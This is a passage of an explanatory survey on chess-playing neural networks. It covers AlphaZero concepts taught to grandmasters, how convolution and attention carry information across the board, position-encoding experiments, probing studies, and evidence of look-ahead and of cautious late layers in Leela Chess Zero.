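In one puzzle, White is choosing its ninth move. The grandmaster plays the bishop to e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays it to g5 instead, inviting Black to attack it by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. This gives the same position as the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

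This matters a few moves later. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes a pawn there. Black then moves a knight to g4, which opens a line from Black's bishop to the white queen. Instead of saving the queen, White captures the knight, lets the bishop take the queen, and recaptures the bishop. White has given up a queen, mainly for a knight and a bishop, and has no immediate checkmate, but continues to develop pieces. White is better because Black's pawn on h6 leaves the king vulnerable, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is on h7.

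Human players are familiar with provoking weaknesses, developing pieces and sacrificing queens, but combining them to get a long-term advantage is unusual. The team found the same concept in a later position from another game, in which White quietly moves the queen to d2. This prepares a pawn sacrifice on b4, even though White's king is behind that pawn, on b1. The grandmaster called this plan "not natural", and it goes against the usual advice to protect one's material and king.

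Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic or preventive goals, often while improving the placement of the pieces. They concede that exactly what the two positions have in common may be unclear. They fitted a graph relating this concept to known ones and found links to White's control of space and to recapturing. These links make sense for the examples, but many other chess plans also involve space and recaptures. The grandmaster who studied this concept improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

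### Concept, calculation or habit

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* questions whether the grandmasters learned much about concepts. People often recognize a familiar idea in a position but reject the move because they miss something critical later in the line. In the bishop puzzle, for example, the case for moving to g5 rests partly on a queen sacrifice four moves later. On this view, the grandmasters missed AlphaZero's moves because they calculate less well. The study would then have measured a difference in calculation, which its definition of superhuman knowledge was meant to exclude.

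The student network is some evidence against this view. It learned to choose AlphaZero's moves in new prototypes with its policy head alone, so these positions must contain patterns that a network can pick up without a tree search, although people may not be able to use them. Weaker calculation also doesn't explain why scores rose after the second phase, because nobody becomes much better at calculating from a dozen examples.

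The rise could, though, come from players noticing that many of AlphaZero's solutions go against ordinary principles and learning to distrust the natural move, whatever the concept. The team acknowledges this but argues that top players are less susceptible because they already look for non-obvious ideas. That is plausible, but the student's improvement in random positions suggests that training on prototypes can also have general benefits.

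The grandmaster study had no control group, unlike the student experiment. Without recruiting more players, the team could have taught each grandmaster one set of concepts and tested them on another. If scores had risen just as much, the players would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style or about solving such puzzles. Randomly assigning the puzzles prevents a systematic difference in difficulty between the phases, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could easily be harder by chance. The team also names overthinking as a possible influence on the scores.

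The scoring is another problem, because a move counts as correct if AlphaZero chose it. The team looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so the puzzles may include choices between nearly equal moves, like the replies to the Ruy Lopez. A grandmaster could then lose a point for a good move and later gain one just by matching AlphaZero's choice. Evaluating the moves with a strong independent engine would show whether the grandmasters had become better at these positions or only more like AlphaZero.

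Schut and colleagues became more cautious in their claims. In 2023, they wrote that they had shown top experts can learn the concepts. In the 2025 version, they write that the results suggest this, call the work a proof of concept, and say that statistical conclusions require a larger study.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with other grandmasters, but *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes a teaching experiment with the kind of comparison group that the chess study lacks. Participants learned a strategy for choosing informative examples in problems about electrical circuits, then faced problems with a similar structure in two new subjects. One group learned from examples alone, another also received explanations generated with a language model, and a third received short explanations written by experts. The generated explanations were not yet good enough to teach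 the strategy, and measures of their quality poorly predicted what people learned from them. The task is very different from chess, but the result shows why it is important to include a group that learns without help.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes, but does not carry out, a different test for superhuman chess concepts. A model would show a person examples of a concept and quiz them to find gaps in their understanding. The person would then predict whether the concept is present in new positions. This would separate recognising a concept from calculating the best move, and so address the Lichess writer's doubts.

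*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* also looks for concepts by comparing preferred lines with inferior ones, using Leela Chess Zero. It trains a sparse autoencoder to pick out the features that distinguish the two kinds of line, rather than solving for one direction per plan. It does not test whether people can learn the resulting concepts.

### Why grandmasters might lack a learnable concept

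If the improvement is real, centuries of human play had not made these concepts part of how the best players choose their moves, even though grandmasters could start using some of them after seeing a few examples. The game may favour the concepts without leading every strong learner to them. Fixed limits of the human mind can't entirely explain the gap between the grandmasters and AlphaZero, because teaching narrowed it.

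Schut and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between AlphaZero and human players. The first is that people have expectations about which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. The second is that their goals differ. AlphaZero trains to play optimally, but a tournament player can do well with a slightly inferior move that a tired opponent will struggle to answer. If the second explanation is right, the training signal causes part of the gap, even though both play by the same rules.

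The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human players, even though the grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts they saw. The first filter removed whatever the student network couldn't learn, so the grandmasters never saw it. The five concepts that brought no improvement may be too hard for people to learn from examples, or four test puzzles may have been too few to detect any learning.

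It is also unclear whether the new concepts come from chess or from this particular network. Schut and colleagues don't report looking for them in an AlphaZero trained from a different random start. If a second network had developed the same concepts, they would more likely reflect something about chess that human players had overlooked. Otherwise, the grandmasters may have learned concepts peculiar to one network.

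## How convolution and attention carry information across the chessboard

A threat in chess can involve squares at opposite ends of the board. To detect it, a network must combine information about both squares, and the number of steps this takes depends on the network's design.

### Seven steps from corner to corner

AlphaZero's 3×3 convolutions use only a square and its eight neighbours, so information travels at most one square per convolution, in any direction. After $n$ convolutions, an activation's receptive field, the part of the board it can depend on, extends $n$ squares each way. A bishop on a1 can influence the activations at b2 after one convolution, c3 after two and h8 after seven. *Transformer Progress* (2024), a post from the developers of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), gives the same minimum of seven. Central squares need fewer convolutions to receive information from the whole board.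 For example, e4 needs four, since no square is more than four steps away.

A bishop's influence also has to stop at the first piece in its way. The following rule, invented for illustration, handles this with the operations a convolutional network has, a weighted sum over neighbours followed by setting negative results to zero. Let $s'$ be the square diagonally below and to the left of $s$. Let $B(s')$ be 1 if a white bishop or queen stands there, and $N(s')$ be 1 if any other piece does. Start with $r_0 = 0$ everywhere and repeat

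$$r_{k+1}(s) = \max\big(0,\; r_k(s') + B(s') - 8N(s')\big)$$

With a bishop on a1 and an otherwise empty diagonal, $r$ becomes 1 on b2 after the first convolution and on h8 after the seventh. If there is a pawn on e5, the signal reaches e5 after four convolutions. The sum for f6 is then $1 - 8 = -7$, which becomes 0, so the signal goes no further.

A convolution uses the same weights at every square, so a network that learns this step can use it anywhere on the board. But each convolution has its own weights, so the network has to learn the step again at every depth.

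### The three-square moves in AlphaZero's first layer

One of the factors that McGrath and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero's activations shows the diagonal moves available to the player whose turn it is, and another shows the opponent's. In the first layer, the factor covers only moves of up to three squares towards the upper right of the board. Longer moves appear in later layers.

A single convolution carries information only one square, so it can't produce the three-square move that the factor shows. The way the layers are numbered probably explains this. Each residual block contains two convolutions, and another convolution processes the input before the first block. If "the first layer" ends after the first block, it includes three convolutions, which together carry information up to three squares.

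Elsewhere, McGrath and colleagues treat layer 1 as a single 3×3 convolution, and their formula for residual blocks applies only from layer 2 onward. The table shows the reach under both numberings.

| Convolutions so far | Reach in squares | Layer, if layer 1 includes the first block | Layer, if layer 1 is the input convolution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
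| 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The numberings differ by only one layer, so every square can receive information from the whole board by layer 3 or 4 of 20, depending on the numbering.

### Why long-range threats appear deeper

McGrath and colleagues use this limit to explain why probe scores for threats rise gradually over the first layers. In the early layers, a probe can detect an attack on the queen only if the attacking piece is nearby, and it can detect captures from farther away only in deeper layers.

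The probe adds up activations from the whole board, but to detect a bishop on a1 attacking a queen on h8, it needs some single activation that depends on the entire diagonal. The sum of a number for "bishop on a1" and a number for "queen on h8" doesn't depend on whether the squares between them are empty. The activation that covers the diagonal doesn't have to be on the queen's square. An activation on e5, four squares from a1 and three from h8, has the whole diagonal in its window after four convolutions. A probe could therefore detect this threat three convolutions before the bishop's influence reaches the queen's square.

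The distance information can travel explains only the first few layers of the rise in scores. Most scores keep rising until about layer 10, and the score for mate threats rises beyond that, although information from any square can reach every other square much earlier. The network probably uses the extra layers for the computation itself. To detect a mate in one, a network has to find the possible checks and then work out whether the king can move away or another piece can capture or block the attacker. Each of these steps can involve lines across the board, so a convolutional network may have to carry information over the same distance several times.

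Some fairly complex quantities still appear early. In layer 3, McGrath and colleagues found a factor that counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which is useful for working out exchanges.

### Why activations stay tied to their squares

All these factor maps assume that the activations at the position of e4 describe e4 and its surroundings. Convolution alone doesn't guarantee this, because a network could shift all its information one square to the right at some layer and continue from there. Residual connections make this unlikely. From layer 2 onwards, each layer computes

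$$\mathbf{z}^{l} = \max\big(0,\; \mathbf{z}^{l-1} + g^{l}(\mathbf{z}^{l-1})\big)$$

where $g^l$ is the output of the block's two convolutions. (The network also caps activations at 15.) Every activation starts as a copy of the one at the same position in the layer before, and the block adds a correction. If the correction is zero, the information stays where it is. To move it, the block would have to learn to erase the old value and write a neighbour's in its place.

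McGrath and colleagues followed single activations at the e4 square through all 20 layers, using 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games to find which pieces each activation varies with. One responds to opposing central pawns from the first layer to the last. Another concerns e4 throughout, but it responds first to an enemy light-squared bishop in the centre, then to an enemy pawn on e4, and finally to a knight on c3 that attacks e4.

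These correlations can be misleading. An activation that detects three pieces side by side on d3, e3 and f3 also seemed to respond to rooks on a1 and a8. The rooks' positions correlate with the activation because the three-piece pattern occurs mostly in certain openings, when the rooks are still in their corners.

The output also keeps information tied to squares. According to the 2022 version of McGrath and colleagues' paper, the policy head uses only 1×1 convolutions, which process each square separately from its neighbours. The 73 numbers for moves that start on e4 therefore depend only on the last layer's activations at e4, so training rewards the network for bringing information relevant to a piece's moves to the square where the piece stands. McGrath and colleagues caution that the architecture favours this alignment but doesn't enforce it.

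In the first layer, a few activations respond equally to a bishop or a queen on a given square, and others to a rook or a queen. The input has a separate grid for each kind of piece, so nobody gave the network the categories "moves diagonally" and "moves along ranks and files". Convolution doesn't make these groupings more likely than, say, bishops with knights, so they probably come from the rules of chess.

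### Attention has no distance, and no geometry either

A transformer has no limit on reach. In Leela's transformers, each of the 64 squares is a token, one of the items that the network processes in parallel. In a part of the network called an attention head, every square $i$, described by a list of numbers $\mathbf{x}_i$, gets a score for every square $j$. The scores then become weights that add up to 1:

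$$e_{ij} = \frac{(\mathbf{x}_i W^Q)(\mathbf{x}_j W^K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad \mathbf{z}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(\mathbf{x}_j W^V)$$

The matrices $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$ are learned, $d$ is the length of the lists, and $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the information that square $i$ receives. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is large when $i$ is a1 and $j$ is h8, a1 receives information from h8 in the first layer.

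The attention formula contains nothing about where the squares are. If you shuffle the 64 squares, the outputs are shuffled in the same way but otherwise unchanged, so a1 is no more closely related to b2 than to g5. Convolution builds in which squares are adjacent, but makes it hard to identify a pawn's rank. Leela's input still includes a constant grid that the developers added to help convolutional networks detect the edges of the board.

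A transformer therefore needs a position encoding, a set of learned numbers that tell squares apart or relate them to each other. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, compared three. The simplest is the absolute encoding, which adds a learned list of numbers to each square's description:

$$\mathbf{x}_i \mapsto \mathbf{x}_i + \mathbf{c}_i$$

This tells the network which square is which, but it has to work out from these lists that a1 and h8 share a diagonal.

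The second, a relative bias, adds a learned number $d_{ij}$ to each score. Two pairs of squares share the same number if one pair is the other shifted across the board, so there are $15 \times 15 = 225$ numbers per head. A head can represent bishop moves from every square by learning large values for all diagonal displacements. However, the bias for a pair of squares is the same whatever pieces stand on them.

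The third encoding, which Monroe and Chalmers took from Shaw and colleagues, has learned lists $\mathbf{a}_{ij}$ for every pair of squares:

$$e_{ij} = \frac{(\mathbf{x}_i W^Q + \mathbf{a}^Q_{ij})(\mathbf{x}_j W^K + \mathbf{a}^K_{ij})^\top}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A similar list is added to the information that passes between the squares. Multiplying out the brackets gives a term $(\mathbf{x}_i W^Q)(\mathbf{a}^K_{ij})^\top$, which depends on both what stands on square $i$ and how $i$ and $j$ are related. A square can therefore give more weight to squares a knight's move away when it holds a knight, and to squares on its diagonals when it holds a bishop.

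The Geometric Attention Bias of *Chessformer* makes the bias depend on the whole position. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) identifies it with a module named "smolgen" in Leela's code, and the Lc0 post describes how it works. The module reduces each of the 64 squares to 32 numbers, then compresses the resulting 2,048 numbers to a summary of 256. For each head, it turns this summary into another 256 numbers, which are used to weight 256 learned templates. Each template contains one bias for every pair of squares, and the weighted templates are added to give the final biases. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes the same module in a Leela network with 24 heads per layer. The developers added the module because distant squares matter less to each other in a closed position, where pawns block the lines, than in an open one.

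Here is an example with invented scores. A rook on c1 has 14 squares on its rank and file. If all 64 scores are 0, each square gets a weight of 1/64, or 1.6 per cent. If the bias adds 3 to the 14 squares, together they get 85 per cent of the weight. If the ordinary score adds another 3 for an important enemy knight on c5, that square alone gets 56 per cent. *Chessformer* shows a real head that behaves much like this: the bias picks out squares a rook's move from c1, the ordinary scores pick out important pieces, and together they give the most weight to a pinned knight on c5.

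### How much the geometry is worth

Both teams trained small networks on fixed collections of Leela's self-play games. The networks differed mainly in their position encoding. Move accuracy is how often a network's first choice matches the top move from Leela's search, and result accuracy is how often its predicted outcome matches the game's outcome.

| Experiment | Encoding | Parameters | Move accuracy | Result accuracy | Puzzles solved | Elo |
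|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monroe and Chalmers | Absolute | about 6M | 57.4% | 89.1% | – | – |
| | Relative bias | about 6M | 58.2% | 89.3% | – | – |
| | Shaw | about 6M | 59.3% | 89.5% | – | – |
| *Chessformer* | Absolute | 3.7M | 56.6% | 88.7% | 61.0% | 0 |
| | Relative bias | 3.7M | 57.5% | 88.8% | 63.2% | 40 |
| | Geometric Attention Bias | 4.0M | 58.5% | 89.0% | 64.2% | 83 |
| | Geometric Attention Bias, smaller network | 2.5M | 57.0% | 88.7% | 61.5% | −4 |

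The Elo figures have a margin of 18 points either way. Monroe and Chalmers estimate that doubling a network of this size adds about 1.5 points of move accuracy, so changing from the absolute encoding to Shaw's improves accuracy slightly more than doubling the network would. In the second experiment, the 2.5-million-parameter network with the better encoding plays about as well as the 3.7-million-parameter network with the absolute one. A larger network can evidently make up for an encoding that represents the board's geometry poorly, as one would expect if the encoding mainly affects the resources needed to learn chess.

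Shaw's encoding improves move accuracy over the absolute encoding by 1.8 points, and the Geometric Attention Bias improves it by 1.9. No experiment compares the two directly, so the table doesn't show which is better.

All the encodings predict the result of the game about equally well. Perhaps judging who is winning depends less on exact geometry than choosing a move does. But results are partly unpredictable, so these networks may already be close to the best possible accuracy.

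The benefit also depends on the training target. When *Chessformer* trained similar networks to predict human players' moves, the relative bias did no better than the absolute encoding (54.6 against 54.7 per cent), while the Geometric Attention Bias reached 55.4 per cent.

A position encoding could also impose the wrong geometry. *Chessformer* criticises an earlier DeepMind chess transformer for using rotary embeddings, a technique from language models that treats the squares as a line of text, so that a1 and h8 are as far apart as possible. This criticism may be mistaken, since *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) says the same DeepMind work used a learned position encoding.

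### Convolution against attention at the same size

*Chessformer* also compares a transformer of 191 million parameters with a convolutional Leela network of 195 million. Playing its first-choice moves without search, the transformer reached an Elo rating of 2374, against 2096 for the convolutional network. It also solved 93.5 per cent of a set of puzzles, against 82.1 per cent, and needed about 40 per cent less computation per position. With tree search, its lead fell from 278 Elo points to between 105 and 112, depending on the thinking time. The leads with and without search come from different tournaments, but the drop suggests that search makes up for much of what the convolutional network misses.

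This convolutional network has a depth of 40, and each square's receptive field covers the whole board early on, so reach can't be what limits it. Its squeeze-and-excitation modules also average each channel over the board and use the averages to rescale the channels, which gives every square some information about the whole position at once. The network can represent a long-range threat, but it has to use more of its layers and parameters to do so. The Leela developers recall that their convolutional networks failed to recognise ideas involving distant squares, such as several pieces lined up behind one another, but they give no measurements.

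Attention's unlimited reach wasn't enough on its own. Leela's first transformer, BT1, had about half the parameters of the best convolutional network and was only 13 Elo points stronger without search. The second, BT2, was slightly smaller than BT1 but 123 points stronger than the convolutional network. The main changes in BT2 were smolgen and more attention heads, but it also had three more layers, so we can't attribute the whole gain to better handling of the board's geometry.

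### What the attention maps show

An attention map shows how much weight each square puts on each of the others. In the largest network of Monroe and Chalmers, most heads correspond to the moves of one kind of piece. A bishop head, for example, puts each square's weight on the diagonals through it. These heads keep their pattern even when the piece is no longer on the board. Other heads always put their weight on the opponent's queen, or on squares of the same colour. The *Lc0* developers found piece-movement heads in their own network, BT4, and stress that the network learned them from the training signal alone.

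*Chessformer* compared the geometric bias with the ordinary attention scores on 30,000 positions from human games. For a given square, the bias was similar from one position to the next (average correlation 0.77), but it was almost unrelated between different squares of the same position (0.005). The ordinary scores for a given square were much less similar from one position to the next (0.23), but they were similar between different squares of the same position (0.82). The bias therefore mostly represents how squares are connected, while the ordinary scores represent which pieces matter in the position. The bias does adapt somewhat to the position. In one head, it covers many kinds of moves in the opening but mainly king moves in the endgame, when kings become active.

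Some heads combine movement patterns with the pieces on the board, putting their weight on the opponent's pieces that can move to a given square. One such head in BT4 wrongly treats a knight on d4 as able to move to f6, which is a bishop's move. The developers suspect that, because a black knight and a black bishop can both reach f6, the head gives weight to black knights and bishops on any square from which a knight, bishop or rook could reach f6, even if the piece there doesn't move that way. A probe for "which pieces attack this square" might score well on such a head, although the head's version of the concept differs from a player's.

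Transformers also tie information to squares less strictly than AlphaZero does. In layer 12 of BT4, about half the attention heads put weight on b2, b4 and a3 for no apparent reason. The developers suggest that the network uses these squares to store information about the whole board, in which case the activations at b2 may have little to do with that square.

### From cost to concepts

AlphaZero's convolutional network and these transformers both represent which enemy pieces can move to a given square, but the transformers do so later, even though they can connect any two squares at once. McGrath and colleagues found that layer 3 of AlphaZero's 20 layers contains the factor that counts these pieces. Monroe and Chalmers found the corresponding heads only in the second half of their networks' layers, at every size they examined. The comparison is rough because a factor and an attention head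 are different things, but it suggests that architecture can change where a concept appears without removing it.

This is an easy case, however, because both kinds of network have to output moves, and no network can do that well without representing how pieces move. King safety and a sense of when to give up material are harder tests, because a network could conceivably play well using other concepts instead.

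A convolutional network can be too shallow to represent some concepts. After three convolutions, no single activation can depend on both a1 and h8, so none can represent an open line between them. AlphaZero is far deeper than that. *Chessformer* reports that in early experiments, transformers reached nearly the same strength whether they learned from games played by convolutional networks or by other transformers. The games that convolutional networks play with the help of search therefore seem to contain what a transformer needs to learn, even if those networks fail to represent some concepts.

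The networks in the position-encoding experiments would suit a direct test because, within each experiment, they learned from the same games and differ in little besides their geometry. The two teams measured accuracy, puzzle scores and playing strength, but did not test which concepts the networks had learned. A network that matches Leela's search two percentage points less often may lack a concept, or it may have all the same concepts but compute them less accurately.

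## Human concepts in chess transformers

If playing chess well requires certain concepts, they should appear in transformers as well as in AlphaZero's convolutional network. Since 2024, researchers have found pins, mate threats and planned moves represented inside several chess transformers. One team, however, concluded that representations become increasingly "alien" in the later layers of a strong transformer. This would be evidence against the idea that different architectures learn the same concepts, but much of the result has more ordinary explanations.

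### Six concepts at four depths

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a transformer with 270 million parameters for six strategic concepts. They took positions from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by theme, and trained three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. The first finds a sparse direction along which positions with the concept score higher than those without it, much like the method used to find AlphaZero's concepts for the grandmasters. The second is a linear probe for yes-or-no concepts, and the third is a small neural network.

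The team also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank, which makes memorised openings useless. Players rated above 2200 labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The table gives the accuracy of the first two kinds of probe, all trained on standard chess.

| Concept | Sparse direction: standard chess | Sparse direction: Chess960 | Linear probe: standard chess | Linear probe: Chess960 |
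|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |
| Advance of the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Advance of the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |

Accuracy is highest in layers 2 to 5, reaching about 85 per cent, and typically falls to 50–65 per cent by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the early layers represent chess as people do and that the later layers become less human-like in exchange for better play. They take the lower scores on Chess960 as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns.

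They report that probe accuracy falls by 10 to 20 per cent on Chess960. In their own results, the drop ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three kinds of probe and averages 7.6. With 40 positions that contain a concept and an assumed 40 that don't, an accuracy of 72 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points. Each drop is therefore weak evidence on its own, although accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons.

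A drop in a probe's score may also come from the probe rather than the network. The team trained these probes on standard positions and tested them on Chess960 positions, so a probe may have learned features that merely accompany the concept in standard positions. The team also trained probes on Chess960 alone and found it counterintuitive that some of these scored even lower. But low scores are to be expected, because those probes had to learn 1,024 weights from only about 192 positions.

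### A network trained on Stockfish's judgements

The transformer comes from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) and was trained without self-play. The DeepMind team took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion training examples.

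The input is a line of text rather than a board, with 77 characters for the position followed by one candidate move. The network uses learned position encodings instead of the rotary ones that *Chessformer* criticises, but it still has to learn from examples which characters stand for neighbouring squares. It outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chances. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest expected chance of winning. The network plays well this way, with a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess.

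The transformer differs from AlphaZero in its architecture, input, training positions and training target. The target matters most for convergence. Ruoss and colleagues note that Stockfish 16's evaluation network learned from an earlier Stockfish that used human heuristics, so some human chess concepts could have reached the transformer through its labels. AlphaZero had no such source. If the probes find human concepts in the transformer, they are therefore weaker evidence that those concepts come from the game than the same concepts in AlphaZero. If concepts fade in the later layers, attention is only one of several possible causes.

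### Why the later layers may only look alien

Lomasov and colleagues trained their probes on equal numbers of positions with and without the concept. If the test sets were balanced too, guessing would score 50 per cent. On the scale McGrath and colleagues used for AlphaZero, where guessing scores 0, the best result in the table is 0.71 and the results at layer 15 lie between 0 and 0.3. A score near zero means the probe failed to find the concept, which doesn't show that some other, alien concept has replaced it.

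A probe can also fail to detect information that is present in the network. The third kind of probe scores 12 to 17 points lower than the linear probe on every concept in standard chess, even though it reads all 79 of the network's tokens and the other two kinds read only the last one. With suitable weights it can reproduce any linear probe on that last token, so in principle it should do at least as well. Evidently it had too little data, or too strong a penalty on its weights, to learn such weights. For each yes-or-no concept, McGrath and colleagues had more than thirty times as many training positions as the entire Strategic Test Suite contains.

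The high scores in the early layers are doubtful for a different reason. The team recorded the activations with the network's chosen move already in the input. If that move pushes the g-pawn, a probe can often correctly predict "advance of the f, g and h pawns" from the move, without any concept of a pawn advance as a plan. The scores on standard chess fit this explanation. The four concepts that name a kind of piece or pawn have the highest accuracies with both probes in the table, and the two that don't, open lines and control of the centre, have the lowest. The pattern is weaker on Chess960, where control of the centre scores slightly above knight outposts.

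This could also explain why the scores fall with depth. Ruoss and colleagues describe the network as having 16 layers (Lomasov and colleagues count 18), so layer 15 is close to the output. There the last token only needs to encode how likely the player is to win, and which pawn moved no longer matters. A simple test would be to replace the chosen move with another legal move in the same position and see whether the probe still detects the concept. The probing study reports no probes on the raw input or on an untrained network, the controls that made the AlphaZero results informative.

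Lomasov and colleagues describe the network as becoming less human-like as it becomes more capable, but they compared layers of one trained network rather than networks of different strengths. Ruoss and colleagues also trained versions with 9 million and 136 million parameters, which are about 270 and 40 Elo points weaker than the largest. Probing all three at the same relative depth would test the claim directly.

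Some of the fading is probably real, since Stockfish's threats and imbalance terms also fade in AlphaZero's later layers. AlphaZero is not a transformer, so the fading is not unique to transformers.

### Planned moves on their future squares

Leela Chess Zero is a better comparison to AlphaZero because it also learns from self-play with tree search. Its transformers score a move using the final activations at only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Erik Jenner suspected that Leela might similarly store information about future moves in the activations at those moves' squares.

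Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested for look-ahead without tree search, so any they found had to happen inside the network. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller version did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each side's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third.

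For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then used activation patching, copying one square's activations from the altered position into the original. At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55.

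The team also found that one attention head in layer 12 often carries this information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, setting the single attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect. A probe could also predict the third move from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy.

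The square a player will move to after the opponent replies is a function of the position, so it counts as a concept under McGrath and colleagues' definition. The evidence for it is stronger than for any concept on their list, because a probe can decode it and the network's choice of move depends on it. But the puzzles are a special sample. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. Before filtering, the figure was 47 per cent. The effects are weaker in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square.

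*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* follows this up by sorting puzzles by which moves share a landing square. The head in layer 12 is important when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the third move lands on a different square. When all three moves land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. When they land on three different squares, no single head has a strong effect. The study also finds traces of the fifth move and fainter traces of the seventh. In positions with two good lines, it finds signs of both lines.

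A chess player would call all of this calculating ahead, but Leela seems to do it with partly different mechanisms depending on where the pieces land, as the theory of fractured representations would predict. This difference may have little to do with attention, but nobody appears to have run the same test on a convolutional Leela.

### Correct moves that the last layers discard

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, examines the same Leela network one layer at a time. The researchers switch off everything after a given layer, apart from some rescaling, and pass that layer's activations to the part of the network that chooses moves, which gives a complete set of move probabilities for each layer. In a tournament between these truncated versions and the full network, the version that stops at layer 5 reached 993 Elo, the one that stops at layer 10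 reached 1082, and the full network reached 2268. Most of the playing strength appears in the last few layers.

The last layers sometimes turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Using the filters from the look-ahead study, the researchers collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", which an intermediate layer solves but the full network gets wrong. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87 per cent of them, and in 68 per cent the full network plays a quiet move instead. Almost half lead to checkmate.

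Leela does look ahead in these positions. The same patching experiments gave similar though somewhat smaller effects, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. The network's value head also rates the position after the correct move higher in 97 per cent of cases.

To find out what changes between layers, the researchers measured which of Stockfish 8's concepts each layer's preferred moves tend to improve. If $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, and $\Delta c_m$ is the change in concept $c$ that the move causes, the layer's preference for the concept is

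$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Suppose a layer gives 70 per cent to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 30 per cent to one that lowers it by 10. Its preference for king safety is $0.7 \times 20 - 0.3 \times 10 = 11$. In Leela, the early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

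The researchers then altered the activations at layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 that the original had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved, which raised the share solved from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. Random changes of the same size helped much less.

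This is good evidence that caution contributes to the mistakes, but it is less specific than the 71.7 per cent suggests. The same change also solved 34 per cent of the general-set puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than recover solutions the network had already found. Bold moves are correct unusually often in puzzles, and a push towards bold play should help with many of them for that reason alone.

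The experiment also does not show that Leela has a unit for king safety or threats. The researchers chose the direction of the change by calculating which activations would most alter the network's preference for moves that affect the concept. They could have calculated such a direction for any measurable property of moves, even one no player cares about. The experiment shows that the network's choices can depend on something close to a human concept, but not that the network divides chess into the same concepts people do.

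When the team ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave an average of 93 per cent of its visits to the correct move, so the mistakes don't come from a flaw in the training target either. Most likely, the network learns to prefer safe moves because they are usually right in self-play games, and it still prefers them in rare positions where they are wrong.

These results count against the idea that networks' reasoning becomes less human closer to the output. Leela's last layers, which add most of its strength, shift towards protecting the king, as chess teachers recommend. This shift from attack to safety also resembles Kramnik's account of AlphaZero's training, in which the network at first overestimated its own attacks. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since the networks and the measurements are different.

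### Features that nobody asked for

All of these methods start from concepts that people already have. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead trained auxiliary networks to imitate each layer of BT4, a larger Leela transformer, using a few active features at a time (*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*). These networks work like sparse autoencoders but reproduce what a layer computes rather than its activations. Each attention layer and each feed-forward layer (which processes each square separately) gets 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any square.

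The team selected some features, wrote a rule for each, and checked the rules against positions. Precision is how often the rule holds when the feature is active, and recall is how often the feature is active when the rule holds.

| What the feature responds to | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
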